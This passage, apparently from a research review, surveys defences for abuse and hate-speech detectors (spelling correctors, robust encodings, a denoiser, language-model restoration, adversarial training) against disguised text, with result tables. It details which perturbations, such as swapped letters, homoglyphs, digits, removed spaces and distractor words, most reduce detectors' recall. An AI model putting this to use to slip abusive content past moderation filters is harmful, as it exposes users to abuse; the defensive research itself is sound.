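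| Defence | Words wrongly recognised | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one-letter attack | Accuracy, two-letter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with larger second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
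| Recogniser, unknown words replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version with the second recogniser made by far the fewest errors, but the version that replaced every unknown word with "a" withstood the attacks slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of different wrong outputs a corrector can produce. Sensitivity matters as well as the number of errors because an attacker who can try many misspellings needs only one that makes the classifier fail.

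A word recogniser that makes more errors can still leave an attacker fewer ways to fool the classifier. Suppose an attacker tries 100 misspellings of "idiot". One recogniser restores 95 of them and turns the other five into five different wrong words, so the attacker has five wrong inputs to try on the classifier. Another restores only 90 but turns the other ten into "a", which leaves the attacker just one. Passing unknown words on unchanged is worse than either for a model like BERT, because its subword tokeniser turns almost every new misspelling into a different sequence of pieces.

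However, the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% in a second task, deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, because the recogniser had replaced correctly spelt names. The loss of accuracy could be greater in abuse detection, which Pruthi and colleagues did not test. A film review usually contains several words that reveal the writer's opinion, so losing one may do little harm. But if the recogniser had never learned the word "idiot", it would remove the only abusive word in "You are an idiot".

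The test conditions also suited the recogniser, because the attack changed only inner letters and the recogniser had trained on the same four perturbation types. Kurita and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the order of inner letters cannot distinguish "there" from "three" by spelling alone. They add that this design cannot handle homoglyphs, which a rule-based normaliser would have to replace first.

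Adversarial training raised accuracy by little more than one point under one-letter attacks and lowered it under two-letter attacks. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the retrained models fitted their training examples well but failed when the attack misspelt words that had not been misspelt in training. The recogniser was trained on the correct spelling of every word, while the classifier had to learn about misspellings from one sentiment label per review.

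### One code for a word and its typos

These correctors all try to find the right word. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead groups words and their typos into clusters and gives each cluster one code. The classifier trains on sequences of these codes rather than on words, so it doesn't need the correct spelling of "idiot" as long as "idiot" and its misspellings always receive the same code.

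Different words can share a typo. "Clown" and "crown" can both become "cown" when someone leaves out a letter. If the two words have different codes, "cown" can match only one of them, so the typo will change the classifier's input when the writer meant the other. If they have the same code, this typo no longer matters, but the classifier can't distinguish "You are a clown" from "You are a crown".

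Jones and colleagues call the two aims stability and fidelity. Stability means that the typos of a word lead to few different codes. For a set of clusters C, they define it as

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. The best possible result is one code per word, which requires putting all words that share a typo in the same cluster. This can create long chains. In one of their examples, "at" and "about" end up together without sharing a typo, because other words connect them.

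Fidelity is highest when every word has its own code, and merging two frequent words lowers it more than merging a frequent word with a rare one. The final method maximises a weighted sum of fidelity and stability, so "at" and "about" can have separate codes at a small loss of stability. A typo that could belong to several clusters is assigned to the cluster of the most frequent word that could have produced it. Strings that are not typos of any known word share one code for unknown words.

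This design allows a guarantee that spelling correctors can't provide. If all permitted typos of each word in a sentence map to the same code as the word itself, no combination of typos can change the classifier's output. If a few words have more than one possible code, a program can check every combination. For example, three words with two possible codes each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 encoded sentences, even though the number of possible misspelt sentences may be very large. Researchers can therefore calculate the classifier's exact accuracy under the worst permitted attack, whereas testing with an attack program shows only whether that program found a successful attack.

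Averaged over six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, BERT with these codes was correct on 71.3% of sentences whatever the typos. Against a simple attack program, BERT scored 35.3% with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, and 12.2% when trained on randomly misspelt text instead. The recogniser did much worse than in its original test partly because this attacker could misspell every word instead of changing one or two letters in the sentence.

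The guarantee covers any combination of edits with at most one per word. It does not cover two edits in the same word, such as the two extra letters in "idiiiot". It also does not cover added spaces, synonyms or distractors. Because the method assigns each word's code without regard to its neighbours, it cannot give "duck" one code as an insult and another as a bird.

GLUE has no abuse-detection task, so the 71.3% is weak evidence of how many disguised insults a detector with these codes would catch. The loss of fidelity may matter more in abuse detection, because if an insult shares a code with a common harmless word, the detector would either miss the insult or raise false alarms on the harmless word. The classifier could still use the rest of the sentence to tell the two apart, although a short insult provides little context.

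### The Contextual Denoising Autoencoder

Kurita and colleagues tested their model, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder (the denoiser), on toxic text. It combines the spelling of each word with its context. One network turns the characters of each word into a vector. A second, a transformer like BERT but much smaller, compares the vectors of all the words in the sentence. During training, the denoiser predicts the original words from perturbed text.

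Kurita and colleagues joined vectors from inside the trained denoiser to ordinary word vectors from a system called fastText, and trained a detector on the combination. Because the detector does not receive corrected text, the method is not input normalisation in the strict sense, and a moderator could not inspect a corrected message to see what had gone wrong.

The attack targeted 50,000 words associated with toxicity in a collection of 1.8 million comments. When a message contained one of these words, a program scrambled its inner letters, inserted homoglyphs or substituted the dictionary word with the most similar spelling. The program also copied harmless passages from the message to its end as distractors. To check that the messages remained toxic, Kurita and colleagues had ten people give 800 ratings to original and perturbed versions of 200 comments. They found no statistically significant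 difference between the two versions, although a test of this size could have missed a small one.

The main test used Jigsaw 2018, which has about 159,000 labelled Wikipedia comments for training and 64,000 for testing. The table gives recall.

| Detector | Clean text | Combined perturbations | Combined perturbations, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.643 |
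| Denoiser with fastText | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.733 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| BERT and denoiser together | – | 0.725 | 0.799 |

The fairest comparison for the denoiser is with fastText, because the two used similar detectors. Without adversarial training, the denoiser raised recall on perturbed text from 0.485 to 0.597 and lowered it on clean text by less than 0.01. Adversarial training alone raised fastText's recall on perturbed text to 0.643, and the two defences together raised it to 0.733. The defences therefore complemented each other, and adversarial training contributed slightly more.

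The denoiser caught about as many perturbed toxic comments as BERT did with no defence, with a recall of 0.597 against BERT's 0.604. With adversarial training, BERT recovered about half of the recall it had lost and moved ahead of the denoiser. Averaging the two models' scores after adversarial training gave the best result, a recall of 0.799 on perturbed comments, compared with 0.914 for BERT on clean text.

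The ensemble worked because the two models had different weaknesses. When Kurita and colleagues applied only character changes, the denoiser's recall was 0.642 and BERT's was 0.608. With only distractors, the denoiser scored 0.810 and BERT 0.882, so character changes did far more damage to both models. Adversarial training on character changes raised recall on them to 0.706 for the denoiser and 0.697 for BERT, nearly closing the gap between the models.

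On OffensEval 2019, a set of tweets, the denoiser did better. BERT's recall fell from 0.721 to 0.342 under combined perturbations and recovered only to 0.446 with adversarial training. The denoiser's recall fell from 0.742 to 0.388 and recovered to 0.596. The ensemble was only slightly better, at 0.604. But the test set had only 860 tweets, about a third of them offensive, so these figures are less certain than those from Jigsaw 2018.

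Adversarial training helped BERT catch more disguised abuse partly by making it flag more comments in general, which also produced more false alarms. On perturbed Jigsaw comments, Kurita and colleagues report that recall rose from 0.604 to 0.765, while F1 for toxic comments rose only from 0.596 to 0.614. These figures imply that precision fell from about 0.59 to 0.51.

The drop in performance on clean text follows the same pattern. After adversarial training on combined perturbations, BERT's F1 on clean comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653 and the denoiser's from 0.677 to 0.651. BERT's recall hardly changed and the denoiser's rose slightly, to 0.912, but precision fell from about 0.55 to 0.51 for both. Of every 100 comments that each detector flagged, about 49 would be harmless, up from about 45. On a forum, this defence would mean more work for moderators and more wrongly flagged users.

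Kurita and colleagues recommend the denoiser partly because it requires less knowledge of the attack. They perturbed 70% of all words in its training text, toxic or not, so it did not need the attacker's word list, whereas adversarial training used that list, which a real defender would not have. However, although the test comments were new to the denoiser, it had trained on the same perturbation types. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing which character changes to expect, but argue that only a limited number leave a word readable. Their experiment did not test that argument, because it included no unseen perturbation types.

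### Language models that restore text

Sperduti and Moreo found that research on new methods against misspellings had declined since the arrival of large language models, and thought the cost of experiments was a likely reason. But these models can also serve as a new kind of corrector, because they were trained on a great deal of informal writing and can use a whole sentence to infer what a disguised word means. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure this ability, mainly in Chinese and Korean, where writers have many ways of disguising a word.

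In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on Chinese insults disguised as similar-sounding words, such as "spicy chicken" (làjī) for "rubbish" (lājī). Ordinary spelling correctors suit this task badly because they are trained on accidental errors in fairly standard text. On social media, "spicy chicken" has also become a more common insult than the word it replaces, so a corrector that favours common spellings will tend to leave it unchanged.

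Their method first searches a message for anything that sounds like an entry in a list of toxic words. This finds "spicy chicken", but it also matches the harmless word "clean" (gānjìng) to a slang word for an argumentative person (gàngjīng). A language model then calculates how probable the sentence is with and without each replacement, and the method accepts only replacements that make the sentence more probable. It starts with the one that raises the probability most and recalculates the others after each change. The principle is the same as in the "idiom" example, except that the model scores the whole sentence and the list restricts the candidates to toxic words.

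Ma and colleagues report that their method improves on the best competing method by up to 71% in F1 and 35% in accuracy. These scores measure how well the method finds and corrects disguised characters, so they don't show how many more messages a detector would catch. Like the filter that Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano placed in front of Perspective, the method depends on a list of toxic words, so it cannot restore an insult that is missing from the list.

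Without such a list, restoration is much harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, disguised Korean sentences by combining two to four kinds of change, such as substituting similar sounds or shapes, using foreign scripts and reordering syllables. They asked people and language models to restore harmless sentences and measured the overlap with the originals by chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared runs of characters. Three native speakers averaged 82. GPT-4.1 scored 42 without examples and 53 with five examples. Three smaller open models scored between 8 and 15 without examples and between 34 and 40 after training on the task.

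The three trained models did worse, with scores of 22 to 31, on 144 reviews that real users of travel and map websites had disguised. These reviews were a new source of text, although Lee and colleagues had based their rules on reviews from similar websites.

A low restoration score does not necessarily mean that the abuse will go undetected, because a restorer can recover the insult while getting the rest of the sentence wrong. Lee and colleagues did not run a detector on the restored sentences, but they did train detectors directly on disguised text. One detector, based on a multilingual language model and trained on undisguised text, had an F1 of 95.1 on undisguised sentences and 53.7 on disguised ones. Training on disguised text raised the F1 on disguised sentences to 89.6. The same rules produced the training and test disguises, so the detector was not tested on new types of disguise,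 but the result suggests that a detector can learn to recognise disguised abuse well without first reconstructing the sentence.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, compared these approaches on Chinese text messages. The systems had to recognise fraud, gambling and pornography rather than abuse, but the senders had disguised the messages to get past filters. The test set contained 1,000 real messages, about a quarter of them harmless, and the training set contained 30,000 messages, many of them written and disguised by a large language model. All the systems in the next table used the same 9-billion-parameter language model. Recall is the share of risky messages that the system did not label as harmless.

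| System | Accuracy | Recall | Average time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on messages and labels | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.67 s |
| The same, with 20,000 more disguised messages | 80.6% | 85.1% | 0.68 s |
| Restoration, then classification | 83.4% | 86.2% | 1.42 s |
| Classifier that learned restoration during training | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.71 s |

Restoring the text before classification raised recall by 7 points over the basic classifier, but by only about 1 point over the classifier trained on additional disguised messages. It also doubled the processing time, because each message passed through two large models. For a platform with limited computing power, the extra training data might be the better choice.

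The best system used restoration only during training. Huang and colleagues first taught the model to mark the disguised passages, name the type of disguise and write out the restored message. They then trained it mainly to give the label alone. In use, it labels the original message without writing a restored version, so it is almost as fast as the basic classifier. It also avoids a weakness of two-step systems, in which the restorer's errors are passed to the classifier. It and the two-step system had the lowest false-alarm rate of the trained systems compared, at 2.8%, so its higher recall did not come from flagging more harmless messages.

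In a version without the second stage of training, removing the information about where and how a message was disguised lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 73.8%, while removing the restored text lowered it to 78.6%. Learning to detect a disguise may therefore help a classifier more than learning to undo it, at least for these messages.

However, the comparison may underestimate the two-step system, because its classifier was trained on the original messages, including their disguised words, but tested on restored ones. A classifier trained on restored messages could have learned to compensate for the restorer's typical mistakes.

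## How does adversarial training work, and how well does it handle the perturbations it was trained on?

The Korean detector that Lee and colleagues trained on disguised sentences is an example of adversarial training. Because this method changes the detector, not the text, it doesn't make classifying a message slower. The extra work comes earlier, when developers have to decide which perturbations the detector should withstand and produce examples of them.

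### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss for a message is a number that grows as the detector gives the correct label a lower probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this calculation. They worked on image recognition, but the same objective applies to text:

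min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a message, y is its correct label, θ stands for the detector's parameters and L is the loss. δ is a change to the message, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. E is the average over all the messages the detector might receive, which developers estimate from their training examples. For text, x + δ means the message after the change, whereas for an image, which is a grid of numbers, it is ordinary addition.

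In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change to each message that produces the highest loss. In the outer part, the developer looks for the parameters that minimise the average of these highest losses.

Suppose S allows typos and digits but no added spaces, and the detector gives five versions of an insult the following (invented) probabilities of being abusive. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability.

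| Version | In S? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | Yes, unchanged | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| You are an idiiot | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| You are an id1ot | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| You are an idoit | Yes | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| You are an id iot | No | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The attacker picks "idoit", and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the detector labels it offensive. "Id iot" has a higher loss, but it isn't used in training because it is outside S. The detector may happen to improve on it, but training doesn't optimise for this.

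The choice of S therefore affects what the detector learns. A narrow set leaves out some perturbations that attackers could use, but one that is too wide can include changes that alter the meaning, such as "idiot" to "idiom". A detector trained to flag "You are an idiom" as a possible disguised insult will raise false alarms on harmless sentences about grammar.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) showed this dependence in general text classifiers. Training on spelling changes made the classifiers more resistant to spelling changes and had little effect on clean accuracy, but it did not make them more resistant to attacks that replaced whole words or word fragments. Training on such replacements made the classifiers more resistant to them, but worse on both misspelt and clean text.

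Mądry and colleagues point out that if a model's loss is small on the worst allowed change, no allowed change will fool it. This guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst change. For images, they started their search from 100,000 random points around the same picture and reached very similar losses each time, which suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find. This evidence doesn't carry over to text, because an attacker can't move gradually from one letter to another. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best image networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs.

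### Three ways to find perturbations for training

Trying every allowed change becomes impractical as the number of edits grows. "You are an idiot" has 16 characters, so applying one kind of edit at each position gives 16 versions, and making three edits in a row gives up to 4,096. Developers instead use three approximations that take less computation, which *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) compared on sentiment analysis.

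The simplest form of adversarial training adds randomly perturbed copies of the training messages. This needs no access to the detector's gradients, and a program can make all the copies before training starts. But random copies show the detector typical changes rather than the ones most likely to fool it. If only one misspelling in 100 fools the detector, it will learn little about that misspelling from most copies.

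Another approach searches for perturbations that fool the current detector. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) runs this search on part of each training batch. The program picks one of six kinds of edit, such as deleting or doubling a character, tries it at every position in the message, and selects from the resulting versions. The search has to be repeated throughout training, because a detector that has learned to recognise "idoit" may still miss "idiiot". Li and colleagues seem not to have repeated it when they retrained detectors on TextBugger's output.

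The third approach perturbs the vectors that represent the words and leaves the text unchanged. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, calculate the shift as

r = −ε × g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

Here, s contains the vectors of all the words in the message. The gradient g points in the direction that raises the probability of the correct label fastest, so the minus sign shifts the vectors in the direction that lowers it fastest. Dividing g by its length and multiplying by ε gives the shift a length of ε. This method needs one gradient calculation instead of a search through thousands of misspellings.

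Random shifts work less well than gradient-based shifts of the same size. Miyato and colleagues explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it hardly changes the loss. In their experiments on film reviews, every gradient-based method did better than every method that used random noise. A version that also learned from unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate on clean text from 7.39% to 5.91%.

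### Why a shifted vector is not a misspelling

Suppose "idiot" has the vector (0.8, 0.3), simplified from the hundreds of numbers in a real vector. Adversarial training might shift it to (0.7, 0.3) and teach the detector to treat that point as abusive too. But text can only produce vectors that are in the model's lookup table, and the table may have no entry at or near (0.7, 0.3). In that case, no spelling would produce the input the detector trained on.

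A real misspelling of "idiot" can also split the word into fragments, each with its own vector, and shifting a single vector cannot turn it into several. The fragments' vectors may be far from the vector for "idiot", because the fragments occur in many unrelated words.

Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text. They did not intend it as a defence against attackers, because a shifted word vector doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't change the vectors directly.

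Later researchers have used it as a defence anyway. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) describes a Bengali hate-speech detector trained on shifted vectors in every other pass through the data, to help it resist typos, obfuscation and inconsistent transliteration in YouTube comments. The method is attractive because it takes little compute. Taking a single gradient step roughly halved training time compared with taking several.

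Results so far are mixed on whether training on shifted vectors helps against real changes to text. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that an undefended BERT detector for Jigsaw comments classified none of the adversarial texts in its test correctly. Training on shifted vectors raised this to 42.7% without hurting performance on clean text, but the paper also reports that such training collapsed on Jigsaw data. Switching off two of the network's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, worked better, with 66.0% classified correctly.

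On Jigsaw, adding adversarial texts to the training set worked about as well as switching off the heads, but it lowered accuracy on clean texts by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, adversarial training was the best defence, raising accuracy on adversarial texts by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa. The best method depended on both the dataset and the attack.

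### Seven detectors and six perturbations

In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues published a broad early test of adversarial training for hate-speech detection. They rebuilt seven detectors from earlier papers. Two used character n-grams of length one to five and were trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. The other five were word-based and were trained on tweets.

One study applied six perturbations: swapping two inner letters of a word, replacing letters with numbers, splitting words with spaces, removing all spaces, adding common English words, and adding words that were frequent in the harmless part of the training data. It perturbed only the hateful test messages and did not use the detectors' parameters. For adversarial training, it doubled the training set by adding a randomly perturbed copy of every message, hateful or harmless.

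Each pair of figures in the table gives F1 on the hate class under the same attack, before and after adversarial training. LR is logistic regression, MLP is a small neural network, and CNN+GRU and LSTM are larger networks that read word vectors in order. The codes after the commas are Gröndahl and colleagues' names for the datasets.

| Perturbation | LR character, W | MLP character, W | CNN+GRU, T1* | CNN+GRU, T2 | CNN+GRU, T3 | LSTM, T2 | LR word, T1 |
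|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Typos | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.42 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.03 → 0.76 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.08 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.18 → 0.44 |
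| Spaces removed | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.04 → 0.38 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.18 → 0.70 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| Harmless-class words added | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.14 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.30 |

The CNN+GRU detector trained on T2, a set of racist, sexist and ordinary tweets, shows the best and worst outcomes. Replacing letters with numbers lowered its F1 from 0.76 to 0.09, and adversarial training raised it to 0.77. Removing all spaces instead lowered F1 to 0.00, and adversarial training did not help.

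The number rule always changes a given word the same way. If it turns "idiot" into "1d10t", the perturbed copies contain "1d10t" wherever the originals contain "idiot". The detector adds "1d10t" to its vocabulary and learns that it is abusive, as it did for "idiot", and the test messages contain the same spelling.

Without spaces, a word-based detector treats the whole message as one word. Training on "youareanidiot" adds that string to the vocabulary, but this helps only if someone posts exactly the same sentence again. "Youaresuchanidiot" is a different string, so the detector replaces it with its marker for unknown words. The same happens to almost every test message, offensive or not, and no amount of training can separate messages that have become the same marker. If the detector classifies the marker as harmless, it detects no hate speech and its F1 is zero.

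Typos and inserted spaces fall between these extremes because they are random. A space can split a five-letter word in four places, so a sentence of ten such words has 4¹⁰, or about a million, split versions. Training can't cover them all, but it can teach the detector common fragments such as "id" and "iot". This explains why the T2 detector recovered to only 0.66 when the attack inserted spaces.

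### Why character-based detectors recovered

Removing the spaces also lowered the accuracy of the two character-based detectors, from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56. The text loses only the n-grams that contain a space, so "youareanidiot" still contains every character n-gram in "idiot". Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the lost n-grams matter because they mark where words begin and end. After training on text without spaces, the detectors could rely on the remaining n-grams, and their scores returned to 0.75 and 0.76.

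Gröndahl and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, a form of input normalisation that deletes all spaces from both the training and the test messages. "You are an idiot", "You are an id iot" and "Youareanidiot" then become the same string, so adding or removing spaces can't affect the result. The two detectors scored 0.74 and 0.72 under both attacks, and must score the same on clean text, a loss of no more than 0.03. Adversarial training did slightly better when spaces were missing, but it lowered the scores on inserted spaces from 0.75 to 0.71, although that attack had done no damage without it.

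The zeros in the table come from older detectors. A subword tokeniser would split "youareanidiot" into several known fragments instead of marking the whole string as unknown. The RoBERTa detectors that Bitton and colleagues tested in 2022 lost only about two points of macro F1 when a program merged words, although that attack did not necessarily remove every space.

### Spell checking and added words

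Gröndahl and colleagues tested two defences against typos, adversarial training and a spell checker that corrected the test messages. Averaged over the seven detectors, F1 under attack was 0.38 without a defence, 0.55 with the spell checker and 0.59 with adversarial training. The two defences were within 0.05 of each other on six detectors. On the seventh, a CNN+GRU trained on T3, a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims, F1 was 0.43 with the spell checker and 0.61 with adversarial training.

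*No "Love" Lost*, a response to this work, reproduced five detectors and four of the attacks. It proposed defences that rely on the attacker's text having to stay readable, since a program may also be able to recover a message that people can still read. These defences performed as well as or better than adversarial retraining.

Adding distractor words to messages made both character-based and word-based detectors perform worse. Adversarial training helped by adding the same kinds of words to both hateful and harmless training messages. If "garden" appears equally often in both classes, it is no longer evidence for either. Adversarial training raised the LSTM detector's F1 from 0.15 to 0.69, almost its score on clean text.

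The word-based LR detector was the exception, as adversarial training lowered its F1 under this attack from 0.45 to 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the failure to imbalance in its three-class dataset, where 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets are offensive but not hateful and only 1,430 are hateful. Adding random words to every training message puts most of those words in the largest class, so the detector may learn to associate them with that class.

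### Limits of the 2018 results

Gröndahl and colleagues generated the training and test perturbations with the same procedures, so the high scores show that a detector can learn to handle the kinds of perturbation it was trained on. They did not report how the retrained detectors performed on clean text, or test any defence against their strongest attack, which removed spaces and added a single friendly word. That attack reduced the F1 of the word-based detectors to 0.01 or less and the F1 of the character-based detectors to 0.52 and 0.55.

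The detectors performed much worse on text from a new source, even when it had not been altered to evade detection. The six two-class detectors had macro F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.86 on test messages from their own datasets, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on other datasets. Retraining on the new dataset largely solved the problem for every type of model, so Gröndahl and colleagues argued that the data matter more than the design of the detector. A pre-trained language model scored below the best existing detector on all three Twitter datasets they tried.

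The detectors also raised many false alarms. Gröndahl and colleagues tested five two-class detectors on offensive but non-hateful tweets, and four of them labelled 60% to 77% of the tweets as hateful. Perspective was similarly sensitive to vocabulary, and adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82. An attacker can easily mislead a detector that relies so heavily on individual words by disguising those words.

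More recent types of detector recovered less completely from several perturbations at once, as BERT did in the 2020 test by Kurita and colleagues.

### Training a detector to abstain

A detector could also learn to recognise that someone has altered a message, without deciding whether the message is hateful. Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, call this abstain-based training. They trained a detector with two labels, hateful and not hateful, and generated perturbed messages that fooled it. They then gave these messages a third label, "abstain", mixed them with the clean messages, and trained a new detector on all three labels.

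This is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because the perturbed messages lose their original labels. Khan and colleagues chose it partly because a program has to generate the adversarial examples only once. They acknowledged that defences of this kind are usually less effective than adversarial training.

They tested the method on two German datasets, HASOC 2019 and GermEval 2021, on which their undefended BERT detectors were 84% and 69% accurate. The attacker had full access to the detector, used its attention scores to find the most important words, and misspelt them. The table gives the attack success rates.

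| Defence | HASOC 2019 | GermEval 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 93.5% |
| Abstain-based training | 1% | 11.1% |
| Spelling correction with word vectors | 9.5% | 5.3% |

The low figures for abstain-based training make it look more useful in practice than it is. An abstention keeps the attacker from getting a wrong label, but the platform still doesn't know whether the message is abusive. Khan and colleagues concede that the detector makes no useful prediction on perturbed text. If "You are an idoit" and "See you tomorow" both lead to an abstention, a moderator has to read both. If the platform publishes such messages without review, the insult gets through.

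Khan and colleagues developed the spelling corrector in the last row to avoid this problem. It gives similarly spelt words similar vectors and replaces an unfamiliar word with its nearest neighbour from the training vocabulary, so the detector can still classify the message as hateful or not. The corrector did better than abstention on one dataset and worse on the other. The paper doesn't report accuracy on clean text for either defence, so it doesn't show how often the new detector abstains on unaltered messages or how often the corrector damages them.

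### When hateful messages are rare

Adversarial training can make a detector look more robust while it catches less abuse. Hateful messages are a small minority in most datasets, so a detector can keep its average loss low by labelling messages as harmless when they are hard to classify. Perturbations make more messages hard to classify, which strengthens this tendency.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct it in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*, published online in the INFORMS Journal on Computing on 13 May 2026 (INFORMS, 2026). According to the journal's editorial, *Responsible AI and Data Science for Social Good*, the framework has three parts: adversarial training on word vectors, extra weight for the rarer class, and a term called semantic aggregation that separates hateful from harmless messages.

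The usual remedy for class imbalance is to give the rarer class more weight in training. Suppose a training set has 100 hateful and 900 harmless messages. Giving each hateful message a weight of 5 and each harmless one a weight of 5/9 makes the classes count equally. But the detector now depends heavily on 100 examples and may memorise them. Zhang and colleagues measure this risk by how well a model can fit random noise, and derive an upper bound on it. The bound is proportional to √(Σω²)/N, where ω is the weight of each message and N is the number of messages. Here, the weights raise that factor from 0.032 to 0.053. The bound also grows with the size of the perturbations, so combining weighting with adversarial training compounds the risk of overfitting.

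Semantic aggregation is meant to counteract this. It draws the internal representations of messages in the same class together and moves the two classes further apart. In a simplified model with a linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues show that the share of perturbed messages that the classifier gets wrong is at most

‖w‖²σ² / (γ − ‖w‖ε)²

where w contains the classifier's weights, σ is the spread of the class, γ is its distance from the decision boundary, measured in units of the classifier's score, and ε is the largest allowed shift. If ‖w‖, σ and ε are all 1 and γ is 3, the bound is 25%. Increasing γ to 4 and reducing σ to 0.8 lowers it to 7%. The derivation takes for granted that aggregation achieves this separation on new messages, which only experiments can show. It also measures ε in vector space, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of misspellings.

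The next table compares training methods under a word-replacement attack with full access to the detector. The one-step and multi-step methods are standard forms of adversarial training on vectors.

| Training method | HSOL, accuracy | HSOL, recall | Latent Hatred, accuracy | Latent Hatred, recall | ToxiGen, accuracy | ToxiGen, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
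| One-step adversarial | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Multi-step adversarial | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Semantic aggregated | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

On HSOL, multi-step adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.58 to 0.62, but recall fell from 0.49 to 0.09, meaning the detector missed more than nine out of ten hateful messages. Accuracy alone would therefore make the defence look successful. The semantic aggregated framework raised both measures on HSOL and Latent Hatred, but on ToxiGen it was barely better than multi-step training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ToxiGen's repetitive vocabulary, scarcity of openly hateful words and frequent negation, which make its hate speech harder to recognise.

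The size of the gains is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. On HSOL, the accuracy, precision and recall reported for the ordinary detector imply that about 43% of the test messages were hateful, while those for the new framework imply 30%. Either the methods were tested on different messages or some of the figures are wrong. The reported attack success rates also must not follow the usual definition, which is the share of correctly flagged messages that get through once attacked. Under that definition, the 72.7% rate for the ordinary detector on HSOL would limit its recall under attack to 0.27, which is lower than the recall reported.

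In a separate comparison, adding semantic aggregation raised the framework's recall under attack from 0.39 to 0.71 on HateXplain, from 0.19 to 0.60 on Latent Hatred and from 0.46 to 0.72 on OLID, but hardly changed it on ToxiGen. F1 on clean text also rose on the first three datasets, so the added robustness did not worsen performance on ordinary messages there. The main drawback was computing time. Training took 158 minutes on HSOL instead of 15, and about 33 hours on ToxiGen instead of three, but multi-step adversarial training was just as slow.

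The framework trains only on shifted vectors, so its training includes no misspellings. Against one character-level attack with full access to the detector, it had a recall of 0.72 on HSOL, while none of seven existing detectors exceeded 0.18. Against TextBugger, its recall was only 0.35 on HSOL and 0.12 on OLID, where the best existing detector did slightly better. Against BAE, which uses a language model to insert or replace words, the framework's recall on HSOL was 0.53, the same as that of the best existing detector.

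## Does adversarial training protect against perturbations it was not trained on?

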